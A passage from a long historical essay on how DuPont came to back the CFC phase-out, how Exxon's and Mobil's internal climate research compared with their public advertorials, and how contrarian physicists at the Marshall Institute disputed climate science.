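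McFarland had been the panel's only industry member. He and Steed recommended that DuPont all but eliminate CFC production, and senior management accepted within a week. On 24 March the company announced an "orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that, according to DuPont's own analysis, the Montreal limits would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century, even if countries met them in five years instead of ten. Heckert gave the senators no end date. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas later set the goal at the turn of the century.

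So DuPont decided for itself when the evidence was good enough to trigger its pledge, and it settled on measured losses, thirteen years later.

### Science, regulation or profit

DuPont maintained that it had followed the science. Heckert said the company was determined to act on evidence "rather than on speculation" and did not hesitate once hard evidence appeared. This account fits March 1988 well, when the company refused to act, received unexpectedly bad measurements and reversed itself nine days later. It fits September 1986 less well, because the main new fact then was that production was growing, and Steed and McFarland worked with models much like everyone else's. But their assessment was sincere as far as anyone can tell, and the Freon division would hardly have welcomed its conclusion ten years earlier.

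Kevin Fay, who directed the Alliance, gave a similar account to Congress in 1995. *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (American Institute of Physics, 1995) quotes his admission that in 1980 the industry expected rigorous analysis to disprove the theory. Taking part in the WMO's 1986 assessment later convinced industry representatives that continued growth might be dangerous.

Fear of American regulation explains the timing of the 1986 decision better. The EPA was saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent reduction would stop chlorine from accumulating, and Steed and Fay both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont remembered how much business it had lost to the American aerosol ban. Officials also expected judges to force the EPA into unilateral cuts if the treaty talks failed, according to the National Security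 Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024), an account based on declassified papers. A worldwide agreement would at least bind DuPont's competitors too, and it would probably be milder, since Montreal's 50 percent was far less than the EPA wanted.

DuPont could treat controls as an opportunity because it stood to profit from them. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had made little money since the late 1970s, and large customers received heavy discounts. The companies expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At five times the price, a producer could lose four-fifths of its volume and still take in the same revenue, although the new chemicals cost more to make. They also required complicated processes and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small competitors out. Customers had less reason to resist the higher price because the refrigerant was a small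 part of the cost of a new refrigerator. They cared more about keeping their existing equipment running.

But DuPont had known about the substitutes and their cost since the 1970s. In theory, it could have made the same profit in 1980, when the EPA proposed to extend controls, yet it organized the opposition. The 1980 proposal covered only the United States, so an American producer of expensive substitutes would have gained little abroad while its rivals sold cheap CFCs there. Profit therefore depended on an international agreement, which was not in prospect in 1980. By 1986 the ozone hole had made a treaty plausible and domestic rules likely if the treaty failed.

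These explanations are compatible, and judging by the order of events, I think each played a part: regulation and growing production made DuPont reconsider in 1986, substitutes made controls affordable, and the Trends Panel's findings turned a freeze into a phase-out.

DuPont denied that money had influenced its decision to phase out CFCs. Dwight Bedsole, one of its managers, told Congress that the financial effect was discussed "not one time that week." Even if that is literally true, it is weak evidence about motive, because the company had worked out the commercial consequences two years earlier. Its managers did discuss competitors that week. Malloy, the vice president for external affairs, argued that other producers would publicly leave the CFC business if DuPont did not, and wanted DuPont to get the credit for going first. Mike Harris of the British producer ICI was unimpressed, and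 said it had been "quite clear" that fully halogenated CFCs would eventually disappear.

The CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so their loss cannot explain DuPont's change of policy in 1986, although some observers have suggested that the company gave up CFCs because its patents were expiring. Company officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence. Proprietary technology did matter for the substitutes. When governments negotiated a full phase-out in London in 1990, developing countries wanted access to the new processes, but the final agreement contained no compulsory licensing.

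The new business also turned out worse than DuPont had hoped. Instead of waiting for a replacement solvent, electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC trade. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. These results show that DuPont's forecast was too optimistic, not that profit was unimportant in 1986.

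### Why European producers lagged

Their own countries had not banned CFC aerosols, so ICI and the French company Atochem still had a large market that DuPont had lost. They also suspected that DuPont had changed its policy because it had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to exploit it. Early in 1987 the European industry accepted limits on world production, but only at levels that left room for growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner's study of corporate influence on the treaty.

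The suspicion was reasonable, though DuPont's lead was modest. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and then stopped. It resumed the research in 1986 and spent more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest programme of any producer.

Once the treaty was in place, European companies joined the race to develop CFC substitutes, and governments' positions began to follow the products their companies were developing. DuPont and Atochem invested both in HCFCs, which contain some chlorine but mostly break down in the lower atmosphere, and in HFCs, which contain none. ICI moved more decisively to HFCs. By the early 1990s most European governments, but not France, wanted an earlier end to HCFCs than the United States did. Falkner traces this split to the companies' different investments. It is good evidence that commercial interest shaped what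 governments asked for, even when nobody disputed the science.

### Doubt without the main producers

By 1987 the strongest American resistance to the treaty came from inside the Reagan administration. According to the National Security Archive, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led officials from several departments who tried to reopen basic questions about the science and the cost of controls. In February Paul Gigot, a Wall Street Journal editorial writer on a White House fellowship, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. He warned against penalizing American industry and preferred a freeze. DuPont had also proposed a freeze five months earlier, so Gigot's position was closer to the manufacturers' than to the EPA's.

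In May Hodel suggested to the cabinet's Domestic Policy Council that the government might urge people to protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and sun cream. The Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* describes this "public awareness" campaign as a possible alternative to curbing CFCs. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, replied that crops and wildlife would not be wearing hats. By one widely accepted estimate, each 1 percent loss of ozone would cause 20,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Hodel's idea offered a cheap way to avoid some of that harm, which would make cutting CFCs look less worthwhile even to people who accepted the estimate.

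Hodel's aides defended the proposal by saying that regulation alone conflicted with the president's preference for small government. His spokesman called the proposal one of several options that Reagan should see. A White House official called it "not a serious option", and environmentalists nicknamed it the "Ray-Ban Plan". The major manufacturers, meanwhile, supported the search for a treaty.

Reagan approved the positions of the State Department and the EPA in June, overruling Hodel's group. His economic advisers had found that the benefits of controls far outweighed the costs, and Secretary of State George Shultz had pressed for a decision. The threat from the courts also weakened the case for doing nothing. In the two-country example, a government that refuses to cut pays nothing, but in 1987 a court order might have forced the United States to cut even if other countries did not. Even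 an official who thought the harm unlikely therefore had a reason to want other countries bound as well.

Some people continued to publicly dispute the evidence against CFCs after the treaty. In June 1989 the physicist S. Fred Singer wrote in the magazine National Review that evidence was "firming up" that volcanoes, and perhaps sea spray, put substantial amounts of chlorine into the stratosphere and so diluted the effect of CFCs. The Government Accountability Project (2012), in a critical account, says that fringe politician Lyndon LaRouche's organization built the argument into a conspiracy theory. The industry had promoted the volcano argument in 1975, when the question was still fairly open. Rowland replied in a 1993 lecture that fifteen years of international research had already ruled out volcanoes as an important source of stratospheric chlorine.

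Volcanoes release a great deal of chlorine, mostly as hydrogen chloride. Unlike CFCs, hydrogen chloride dissolves in water, so rain removes most of it before it can reach the stratosphere. Volcanoes also erupted long before the 1970s, so they could not explain why ozone had begun to decline unless eruptions had increased.

Other critics attributed the decline to natural cycles. Ozone does rise and fall with the sun's activity over about eleven years, and with a reversal of the winds above the equator roughly every 28 months. The Trends Panel had subtracted both effects before calculating its losses, and the 1991 international assessment did the same. A cycle should have brought some of the ozone back, but the assessment's summary shows that ozone at northern middle latitudes fell faster in the 1980s than it had on average since 1970. By then the losses extended through the whole year and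 everywhere outside the tropics.

### The hearings of 1995

In 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up its timetable for phasing out CFCs, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. Other countries adopted the same date that November.

After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, two of them tried to undo this. House Majority Whip Tom DeLay proposed a one-sentence bill to repeal the part of the Clean Air Act that protected the ozone layer. John Doolittle's bill would have postponed the deadline to 2000. According to *Junk science on ozone* (Quiggin, 2003), either bill would have amounted to an American withdrawal from the treaty.

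On 20 September 1995 a House subcommittee under Dana Rohrabacher held a hearing on the bills, titled "Stratospheric ozone, myths and realities". Singer testified that there was "no scientific consensus on ozone depletion" and that the earlier deadline rested on a NASA press conference of February 1992 that warned of a possible ozone hole over the Northern Hemisphere. Robert Watson, a White House science official who co-chaired the international assessments, replied that the warning contained no error and that scientists around the world would hardly have changed their minds over a press event. DuPont's lobbying for a faster timetable in 1991, before the press conference, also counts against Singer's account.

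Another witness, the astrophysicist Sallie Baliunas, said that colleagues had discouraged her from research that might contradict the accepted theory. If true, this would be a fair complaint about how scientists treated dissent, but it was not evidence about ozone. When a Democratic member asked Doolittle about the published research, he said he would not get involved in "peer-review mumbo-jumbo". Five months earlier, NOAA (1995) had reported that ozone north of about 30 degrees had been 10 to 20 percent lower that winter than in 1979 and the early 1980s, but cautioned that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the year's low values.

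Fay hurt the bills more than the scientists could. Speaking for the producers and users of CFCs, he told the subcommittee that the scientific basis for the phase-out was credible and had hardly changed since the original decision. He also complained of "political opportunists". Fifteen years earlier, his organization had existed to oppose such controls. Its members had since paid for new chemicals, factories and equipment, and a delay would have favored the companies that had invested least.

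Congress passed neither bill. A repeal would also have needed President Clinton's signature, and his science office had sent Watson to defend the phase-out. In October 1996 the House Science Committee Democrats' *Brown Releases Report on Fringe Science* (1996) announced a staff review that found no credible evidence for the hearing's charges of scientific misconduct, though the review came from the opposing party. By then the American production ban had been in force for nine months.

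## Oil companies' climate research and public statements, 1957 to 2003

### What the industry had heard

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight reach the ground but absorbs part of the heat the ground gives off, so the surface warms as the gas builds up. The makers of CFCs could eventually sell their customers a more expensive substitute, but coal, oil and gas companies could not do the same, because burning their products always makes carbon dioxide. They had more at stake in the science than DuPont did, and some of them followed it long before governments discussed limits.

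The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, commissioned research on carbon dioxide at the California Institute of Technology in 1955. In 1957, scientists at Humble Oil, which later became part of Exxon, published a study of carbon from fossil fuels in the air and the oceans. The physicist Edward Teller warned the API about warming in person in 1959. The API kept track of what President Johnson's science advisers said about the subject in 1965, and it paid the Stanford Research Institute for studies in 1968 and 1969. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, cite the API episodes as evidence of early awareness. The episodes do show that the API received the warning, though a trade association can commission a report and ignore it. From 1979 to 1983 the API also ran a task force on the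 subject, whose members included predecessors of Chevron, according to Geoffrey Supran's testimony to the Senate Budget Committee.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes report in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) that the coal industry also knew about global warming by the 1960s; electric utilities, the French oil company Total, and the carmakers General Motors and Ford by the 1970s; and Shell by the 1980s. These dates come from the earliest documents that researchers have found. A company may have known sooner, or only one employee may have known at the time. Exxon is the only company whose public papers contain enough forecasts to check against later temperatures.

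### Exxon's programme and what managers read

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the corporation's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. He showed a graph by the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell Jr. that projected carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Black stressed the shortcomings of existing climate models before giving his results.

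Exxon then began its own research. From the late 1970s to the mid-1980s it ran a joint programme with Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty observatory, and scientists from both wrote project proposals together. Exxon also fitted out a tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and surface water along its route, which helps show how much of the gas the oceans absorb. A 1980 communications plan gave a commercial reason for the programme, which was that future decisions to control carbon dioxide "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion".

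The papers that reached managers combined a clear central forecast with many caveats. A 1979 internal study said the most widely held theory was that the existing trend in fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", but it also noted "great uncertainty" in the climate models. In 1982 Exxon's research arm widely circulated a proprietary briefing among managers. The briefing gave a best estimate of about 1.3 to 3.1 °C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. It mentioned possible catastrophes, such as the Antarctic ice sheet melting and Florida flooding, but said there was no unambiguous evidence that warming had started and that detection was not expected before 1995.

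At a company conference in 1984, the Exxon scientist Henry Shaw compared Exxon's range of warming estimates with the 1.5 to 4.5 °C range from leading research institutions. Exxon's range was lower at both ends, but the two mostly overlapped. Another 1982 memo described the company's results as "in accord with the scientific consensus" and subject to the same uncertainties.

Mobil, a separate company until it merged with Exxon in 1999, did less research but received much the same message. *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) quotes a 1983 Mobil status report, which said that carbon dioxide would probably double within the next century. If existing theories were right, the average temperature would rise by 1.7 to 3.3 °C, and the sea might rise by 15 to 20 feet. Mobil's staff called the severity of the effects uncertain,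 which was fair in 1983, and warned that governments might restrict fossil fuels if the public became alarmed.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Supran, a historian of science, and his co-authors gathered 32 internal Exxon and ExxonMobil documents and 72 scientific publications by company scientists. They kept every document that gave both a projected temperature over time and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. The twelve that qualified were seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed publications from 1985 to 2003. These contained 16 projections, because some also included projections for high and low emissions.

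All the models were simple by later standards. They calculated the Earth's heat budget, in which more carbon dioxide reduces the heat that escapes to space and the oceans slow the warming by absorbing some of the surplus. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections and had reproduced the other four from outside researchers' work.

Supran and colleagues digitized the printed graphs and compared each projection with the average of five temperature records, from the year of publication to 2019 or the end of the projection. They did this in two ways. The first and more obvious test compares degrees of warming per decade, but a scientist who understood the climate can do badly on it by guessing wrongly how much fuel people would burn.

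The second comparison corrects for such guesses by dividing warming by radiative forcing, the extra heat that human activity traps, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide, the standard formula is 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new concentration to the old. A rise from 340 to 410 parts per million gives about 1 watt, and a doubling gives 3.7. If a model projected 0.5 °C of warming for that 1 watt, its implied response to a doubling is 0.5 times 3.7, or about 1.9 °C. Supran and colleagues calculated the same quantity from actual temperatures and forcing, then compared the two.

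A projection counted as accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for its difference from observation included zero. On warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections passed, two projected too much warming and four too little. When each graph or table was counted once, regardless of how many emission cases it held, 10 of 12 passed. On warming per unit of forcing, 12 of 16 passed by the first count and 9 of 12 by the second. The published range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these different ways of counting. The test is easier to pass with vague forecasts, since a projection with wide error bars is hard to contradict, and two of the failures had no error bars.

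The skill score compares a projection's error with the error of a forecast that the temperature would not change. If the world warmed by 0.2 °C a decade and a scientist had projected 0.15 °C, the projection missed by 0.05 °C and the no-change forecast by 0.2 °C. The projection's error is a quarter as large, so its score is 75 percent. A perfect projection scores 100 percent. A projection of 0.45 °C would have missed by 0.25 °C, more than the no-change forecast, and would score minus 25 percent.

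The 16 projections scored an average of 67 percent on warming per decade, and the 12 from the company's own models averaged 72 percent. The best projection, from a 1985 report chapter by Martin Hoffert of New York University and Exxon's Brian Flannery, scored 99 percent. The earliest, from 1977, overestimated warming and scored minus 22 percent. The projection in the 1982 briefing scored 82 percent but narrowly failed the accuracy test. All the projections together averaged 67 percent on the forcing measure, and those from the company's own models averaged 75 percent.

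A no-change forecast is easy to beat in a warming world, so the comparison with other scientists is more informative. Eighteen projections that academic and government scientists published between 1970 and 2007 averaged 69 percent on both measures. They forecast an average of 0.19 ± 0.03 °C of warming a decade, compared with 0.20 ± 0.04 °C in the Exxon documents. Two of the 18 also appear among the Exxon projections, but removing them made almost no difference. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew decades* (2023) also compares the company's scores with those of NASA scientist James Hansen, whose 1988 projections scored between 38 and 66 percent. That comparison makes Exxon look better because it sets an average over many forecasts beside one scientist's three scenarios.

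The close match is unsurprising, because academics helped to build 11 of the 12 company projections and everyone was working from similar physics. Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists. That is a fair description of its scientists, but the scores measure whether the forecasts came true, which nobody could have known in 1982. A manager who read the briefing that year had a best estimate of substantial warming and a warning that it might be wrong. In terms of the two-country example, he had good reason to put p well above zero, but not at 1.

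The documents also include ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985 that estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, concluded that there was a discernible human influence on the climate.

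### What newspaper readers saw

When the press first reported on its old papers in 2015, ExxonMobil posted documents online and told critics to read them all and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They compared 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and pamphlets, and 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written in the style of editorials) from the New York Times, where Mobil had bought advertorial space every Thursday since 1972.

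One of the two authors read each document and marked the passages that acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and human-caused. A document could acknowledge it, doubt it, do both or take no position. Assuming in passing that emissions cause warming counted as acknowledging it. Both authors then separately coded 36 randomly chosen documents and gave the same overall verdict on 89 percent of them. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

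To allow for honest uncertainty, they excused doubts that warming was real in anything published up to 1990, and doubts that humans caused it in anything published up to 1995. The IPCC concluded that warming was real in 1990 and that humans were causing it in 1995. The table applies these cutoffs.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Mixed or doubting |
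|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 8 |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 12 |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 23 |

Of the 23 advertorials in the last column, 21 expressed plain doubt. Nine of those ran in 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol. In one text from that year, Mobil told readers, "Let's not rush to a decision at Kyoto". It argued that scientists could not predict with certainty whether temperatures would rise, and that the economics "could be devastating". Like DuPont in 1975, Mobil held the science to a stricter standard than its own economic warning. Later work by the same authors found that, among documents that took any position on warming, 58 percent of the advertorials and 4 percent of the peer-reviewed publications suggested that cutting emissions was too difficult or too expensive.

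In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertorial titled "Unsettled Science" in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, with a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, a part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who had reconstructed the temperatures, called the company's use of his data "very misleading", because one part of the ocean cannot represent the planet.

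In 1997 Lee Raymond, chief executive of Exxon and later of ExxonMobil, made similar arguments. He asked whether the Earth was really warming and recalled that some of "today's prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Some scientists had, but only about 14 percent of the relevant papers from 1965 to 1977 predicted cooling, and Exxon's own Black had told its Management Committee to expect warming.

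The contrast between private and public statements is sometimes weaker than it looks. In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Supran and colleagues answer that Exxon's 1982 graph showed a difference of 1.3 °C. But the 1982 briefing gave a range of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and by the standard formula that range implies a difference of 0.5 to 1.3 °C, which puts the graph's figure at the top. Tillerson was still wrong to suggest that the models were no guide at all.

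### The company's defence

ExxonMobil defends itself first by pointing to its openness. Its scientists published more than 50 peer-reviewed articles on climate from 1983 onwards. One of them, Haroon Kheshgi, contributed to the chapter of the 1995 IPCC report that identified the human influence on climate, and co-authored the summary for policymakers of the next report, in 2001. A company trying to hide what it knew would hardly have lent its principal climate scientist to the IPCC. Governments also weren't deprived of information, because if Exxon's forecasts were about as good as everyone else's, a minister could have got the best estimate of warming from a university or NASA.

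Supran and Oreskes agree with ExxonMobil that its researchers "mirrored global understanding". They do not accuse the company of suppressing research, an allegation they called a straw man in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, a 2017 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times. Their complaint is that the company's advertisements contradicted its papers. They estimate that a typical scientific article had tens to hundreds of readers, while an advertorial could reach millions.

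The company's second argument, that views inside the company varied, is stronger than the headline figures suggest. The finding that 80 percent of internal papers acknowledge human-caused warming depends on the allowance for early doubt. Without it, only three of 18 internal papers acknowledge warming without also doubting it, 11 do both, and four only doubt it. According to a 1981 internal text, nobody had yet proved that rising carbon dioxide was a serious problem requiring immediate action. On this evidence, the warning that executives received in the early 1980s came with considerable doubt, and the advertisements of the 1990s could be seen as repeating the doubt without the warning.

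All but two of the internal papers predate the 1990 IPCC report, while most of the advertorials questioning human-caused warming appeared after 1995. Doubts that were reasonable in 1982 had mostly been answered by 1997. The gap in dates also limits the study, because the internal papers give little evidence of what managers thought when they approved the advertisements. For those years the comparison rests mainly on the published articles, which acknowledged human-caused warming while the advertorials questioned it.

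In *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, published in the same journal, ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup (2020) raised further objections. He argued that the 2017 study had looked at less than 3 percent of the available advertorials and had obscured the fact that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies. The second objection was strong, because the internal papers were Exxon's and all the advertorials before the merger were Mobil's, so part of the contrast in the study was between two firms.

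In answer to the first objection, Supran and Oreskes searched the New York Times archive and screened 1,448 advertisements. Most had nothing to do with climate, which explains the low percentage. They found 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, and 28 of them, or 72 percent, expressed doubt. They say this reinforces their original finding, but the share was 81 percent in their smaller sample. Over the longer period from 1972 to 2009, only 31 of 61 expressed doubt, because the later advertorials mostly discussed ways to cut emissions and mentioned the "risks" of climate change without saying that people cause it.

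To account for Exxon and Mobil having been separate companies, they counted the merged company's advertorials alone. Of the 16 that took a position from 2000 to 2004, 12 expressed doubt. By then, ExxonMobil was responsible for both its scientists and its advertising. For Mobil before the merger, they point to the 1983 status report and to grants of $25,000 a year to Lamont-Doherty in the early 1990s. In its proposal for the grants, Mobil said they would give its scientists a first-hand understanding of the oceans' role in warming and help the company take part in the debate on regulation. Exxon's advertising before 1999 is harder to fault, because the pre-merger advertorials were Mobil's. But in a 1996 pamphlet, Exxon said governments were acting on the "unproven theory" that fossil fuels affect the climate.

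Swarup also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a content analysis expert at Cleveland State University, and said she had written it at ExxonMobil's request. Supran and Oreskes replied that the company had hired her to write it for its defence against lawsuits, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. Readers should have been told about the payment, but the reply concerns her motives and leaves open whether her criticism of the method was right.

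One weakness in the method is that the two researchers coded the passages themselves and expected to find a contradiction. Their agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but people with no stake in the result might have classified some passages differently. The researchers did publish the quotations behind every classification, which answers criticism of the method better than any point about funding, because anyone can check them. They say that ExxonMobil has not disputed any of the quotations.

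Supran and Oreskes, like ExxonMobil, have interests in the dispute. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for their 2017 study, and they have earned fees for speaking and writing about it. They have also given expert help to plaintiffs in some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in companies that deny climate science. The 2020 and 2023 papers disclose these connections.

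Selection bias is a harder problem, because nobody outside the company knows how many internal papers exist. The 32 came from journalists, who look for striking papers, from ExxonMobil, which like any company would look for reassuring ones, and from the Climate Investigations Center, a campaigning research group. ExxonMobil accused its critics of cherry-picking statements. It could test that charge by opening its archive, and the authors have asked it to publish a full database of its advertorials.

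### Knowledge and intent

From 1977, Exxon's scientists told senior managers that burning fossil fuels would probably warm the planet. They forecast the rate of warming about as well as anyone, and some of their papers considered how much fuel would have to stay in the ground. Five studies between 1982 and 2005 estimated how much carbon people could still emit while limiting warming to about 2 °C, or carbon dioxide to 550 parts per million. Their estimates for 2015 to 2100 range from 251 to 716 billion tonnes, and a recent calculation of 442 to 651 billion falls within that range. Of all the company's documents, 24 mention that such limits might leave oil and gas reserves unusable, but none of the advertorials do.

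Intent is harder to establish. The most direct evidence is a 1988 Exxon public affairs memo, which proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Exxon and Mobil followed a similar strategy for years. But in 1988 the IPCC had not yet reported, the uncertainty was large, and a company could emphasize it without lying. The same words would look much worse in a memo from 1998, after the IPCC had reported.

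Mobil's internal and public statements were closer together in time. In 1995 it helped write an internal primer for the Global Climate Coalition that found the contrarian theories unconvincing. Two years later it told newspaper readers in an advertisement that "we still don't know" what role man-made greenhouse gases might play. The two statements are compatible, since Mobil could reject the rival theories and still be unsure how large the human effect was. But the advertisement gave readers no indication that Mobil's own experts found the case against human influence weak.

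Nothing in the collection shows an executive approving an advertisement he believed to be false. In 2002, a year after Kheshgi helped write the IPCC's summary, Raymond told an audience that the company did not believe science had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. He was publicly contradicting his own scientists, but he had worked in oil for decades and may simply have thought they were wrong. Being sincere would not make his statement accurate, and readers had no way of knowing that the company's researchers disagreed with him.

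Supran and Oreskes concluded in 2017 that ExxonMobil "misled the public", a judgment about what its advertisements conveyed, and they offered no view on the legal questions. Supran went further in the Potsdam press release, where he called the 2023 results the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claim that critics had falsely accused it of climate malfeasance. Accurate forecasts show what the scientists expected, but they cannot establish malfeasance, which also depends on who approved the advertisements, what those people had read and whether they believed it. Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies partly on the strength of these papers, and their lawyers, unlike historians, can ask a court to make executives testify under oath.

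## Contrarian scientists and their institutes, 1983 to 1997

Mobil's advertisements were easier to discount than a former president of the National Academy of Sciences writing under his own name, because readers could see that an oil company had paid for them. From the late 1980s, four physicists with long public careers were among the best-known American critics of climate science. They were contrarian scientists, meaning that they publicly rejected a conclusion most researchers in the field accepted, whatever their motives.

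### Four physicists

Frederick Seitz, a pioneer of solid-state physics, had led the American Physical Society, the National Academy of Sciences and Rockefeller University. Robert Jastrow, an astrophysicist, had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. In *What Happened to the Greenhouse Effect?*, Jastrow (1992) recalled getting James Hansen started on the problem. Hansen later became the most prominent scientist to warn of global warming. William Nierenberg had worked on the Manhattan Project and became director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in 1965. There he backed Charles Keeling, whose measurements showed carbon dioxide building up in the air, when Keeling struggled to get funding. Fred Singer had run the government's weather satellite service in the 1960s and later held posts at the EPA and the Department of Transportation.

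Opponents often called these men outsiders to climate science. That was fair to Seitz, but less so to Nierenberg, who had co-written an early study of carbon dioxide and climate for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence.

In 1984 Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington to defend President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles that many physicists thought unworkable. The institute later moved into climate because, Jastrow said, the greenhouse effect was one of the "technical issues with a public policy impact". Singer founded the Science and Environmental Policy Project in 1990. According to a critical article on the fossil fuel lobby, republished by Global Policy Forum, it began as an affiliate of a think tank tied to Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church.

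The same men took part in other disputes over regulation. From 1979 Seitz helped the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds distribute money for medical research. Nierenberg chaired a review of acid rain for the Reagan White House, and Singer, who sat on the panel, questioned whether cutting sulphur pollution was worth the cost. In 1994 Singer, who had also disputed the evidence on ozone, helped produce a report attacking the EPA's findings on secondhand smoke for a think tank that had received money from the Tobacco Institute. Seitz's programme paid for basic biomedical research, some of it very good, while Singer's report took the industry's side in a dispute over regulation.

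### The 1983 Academy report

In 1980 Congress subsidized synthetic fuel from coal and shale, which releases more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil, and asked the National Academy to study the consequences. Nierenberg chaired the study committee. Its report, *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983. The committee expected the planet to warm but recommended research and no immediate change in energy policy.

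Oreskes, Conway and Shindell (2008) argue in *From chicken little to Dr. Pangloss* that the committee was challenging a consensus. They say climate scientists already agreed that the world would warm by 2 to 3 °C, probably by the middle of the next century, with serious harm. They accuse Nierenberg of altering the summary for political reasons, to play down the physical scientists' concerns and favour the economists. Oreskes and Conway then told a wider story about the four physicists in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Scepticwatch's *Climate Science 1* (2013) quotes from it the physicist Edward Frieman's verdict on the Academy report: "We knew it was garbage, so we just ignored it." Frieman had worked on climate with Nierenberg at JASON, so he was well placed to know, but he was speaking in 2007, more than twenty years later.

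Nierenberg's son Nicolas and two co-authors used the committee's papers to respond. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) shows that the Academy's climate board chose William Nierenberg in 1979 and confirmed him in September 1980, before Reagan's election, so his place on Reagan's transition team cannot explain the choice. The committee included economists because Congress had asked about economic and social effects.

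They also traced a sentence that Nierenberg had supposedly inserted without evidence, which gave the lower half of the usual range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for doubled carbon dioxide as more probable. It came from a subcommittee that had compared past warming with the rise in carbon dioxide. If the preindustrial level was well under 300 parts per million, people had added more carbon dioxide than others assumed, and the modest warming so far implied a weaker response, below about 3 °C. Another committee member had put the preindustrial level at perhaps 265 parts per million.

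The larger issue is whether the alleged consensus existed. In 1979 JASON forecast 2 to 3 °C of warming but still concluded that it was "not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions". All but two of the Academy's outside reviewers thought the balance of *Changing Climate* about right, and one of those two wanted it to be less alarming. The economist William Nordhaus, a committee member, expected carbon dioxide to double around 2070, while a common assumption of 4.3 percent annual growth in fuel use put the doubling at 2035. Later IPCC projections were close to Nordhaus's.

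The rebuttal is stronger on the specific charges because the errors it identifies can be checked. For example, the 2008 paper took a quotation from a memo on climate forecasting and presented it as Nierenberg's view of the danger. But the rebuttal's lead author was defending his father, and he and his co-authors could not find the draft that reviewers saw, so they could not show how the summary changed in response. Minutes also rarely record pressure from a chairman. In 1983 scientists largely agreed that the planet would warm, but not on what to do about it. The summary's tone still mattered, because the New York Times printed it almost verbatim.

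### Blaming the sun

In his preface to the 1983 report, Nierenberg called carbon dioxide a problem that "should not be avoided or ignored until the fog lifts". In 1989 he, Jastrow and Seitz published *Scientific Perspectives on the Greenhouse Problem* through the Marshall Institute and gave policymakers a reason to wait. They pointed out that much of the century's half-degree warming came before 1940, when emissions were still small, and that temperatures then fell slightly for about three decades while emissions rose sharply. They thought that changes in the sun, inferred from sunspot numbers, fitted the record better and that a quieter sun in the next century might offset much of the greenhouse warming.

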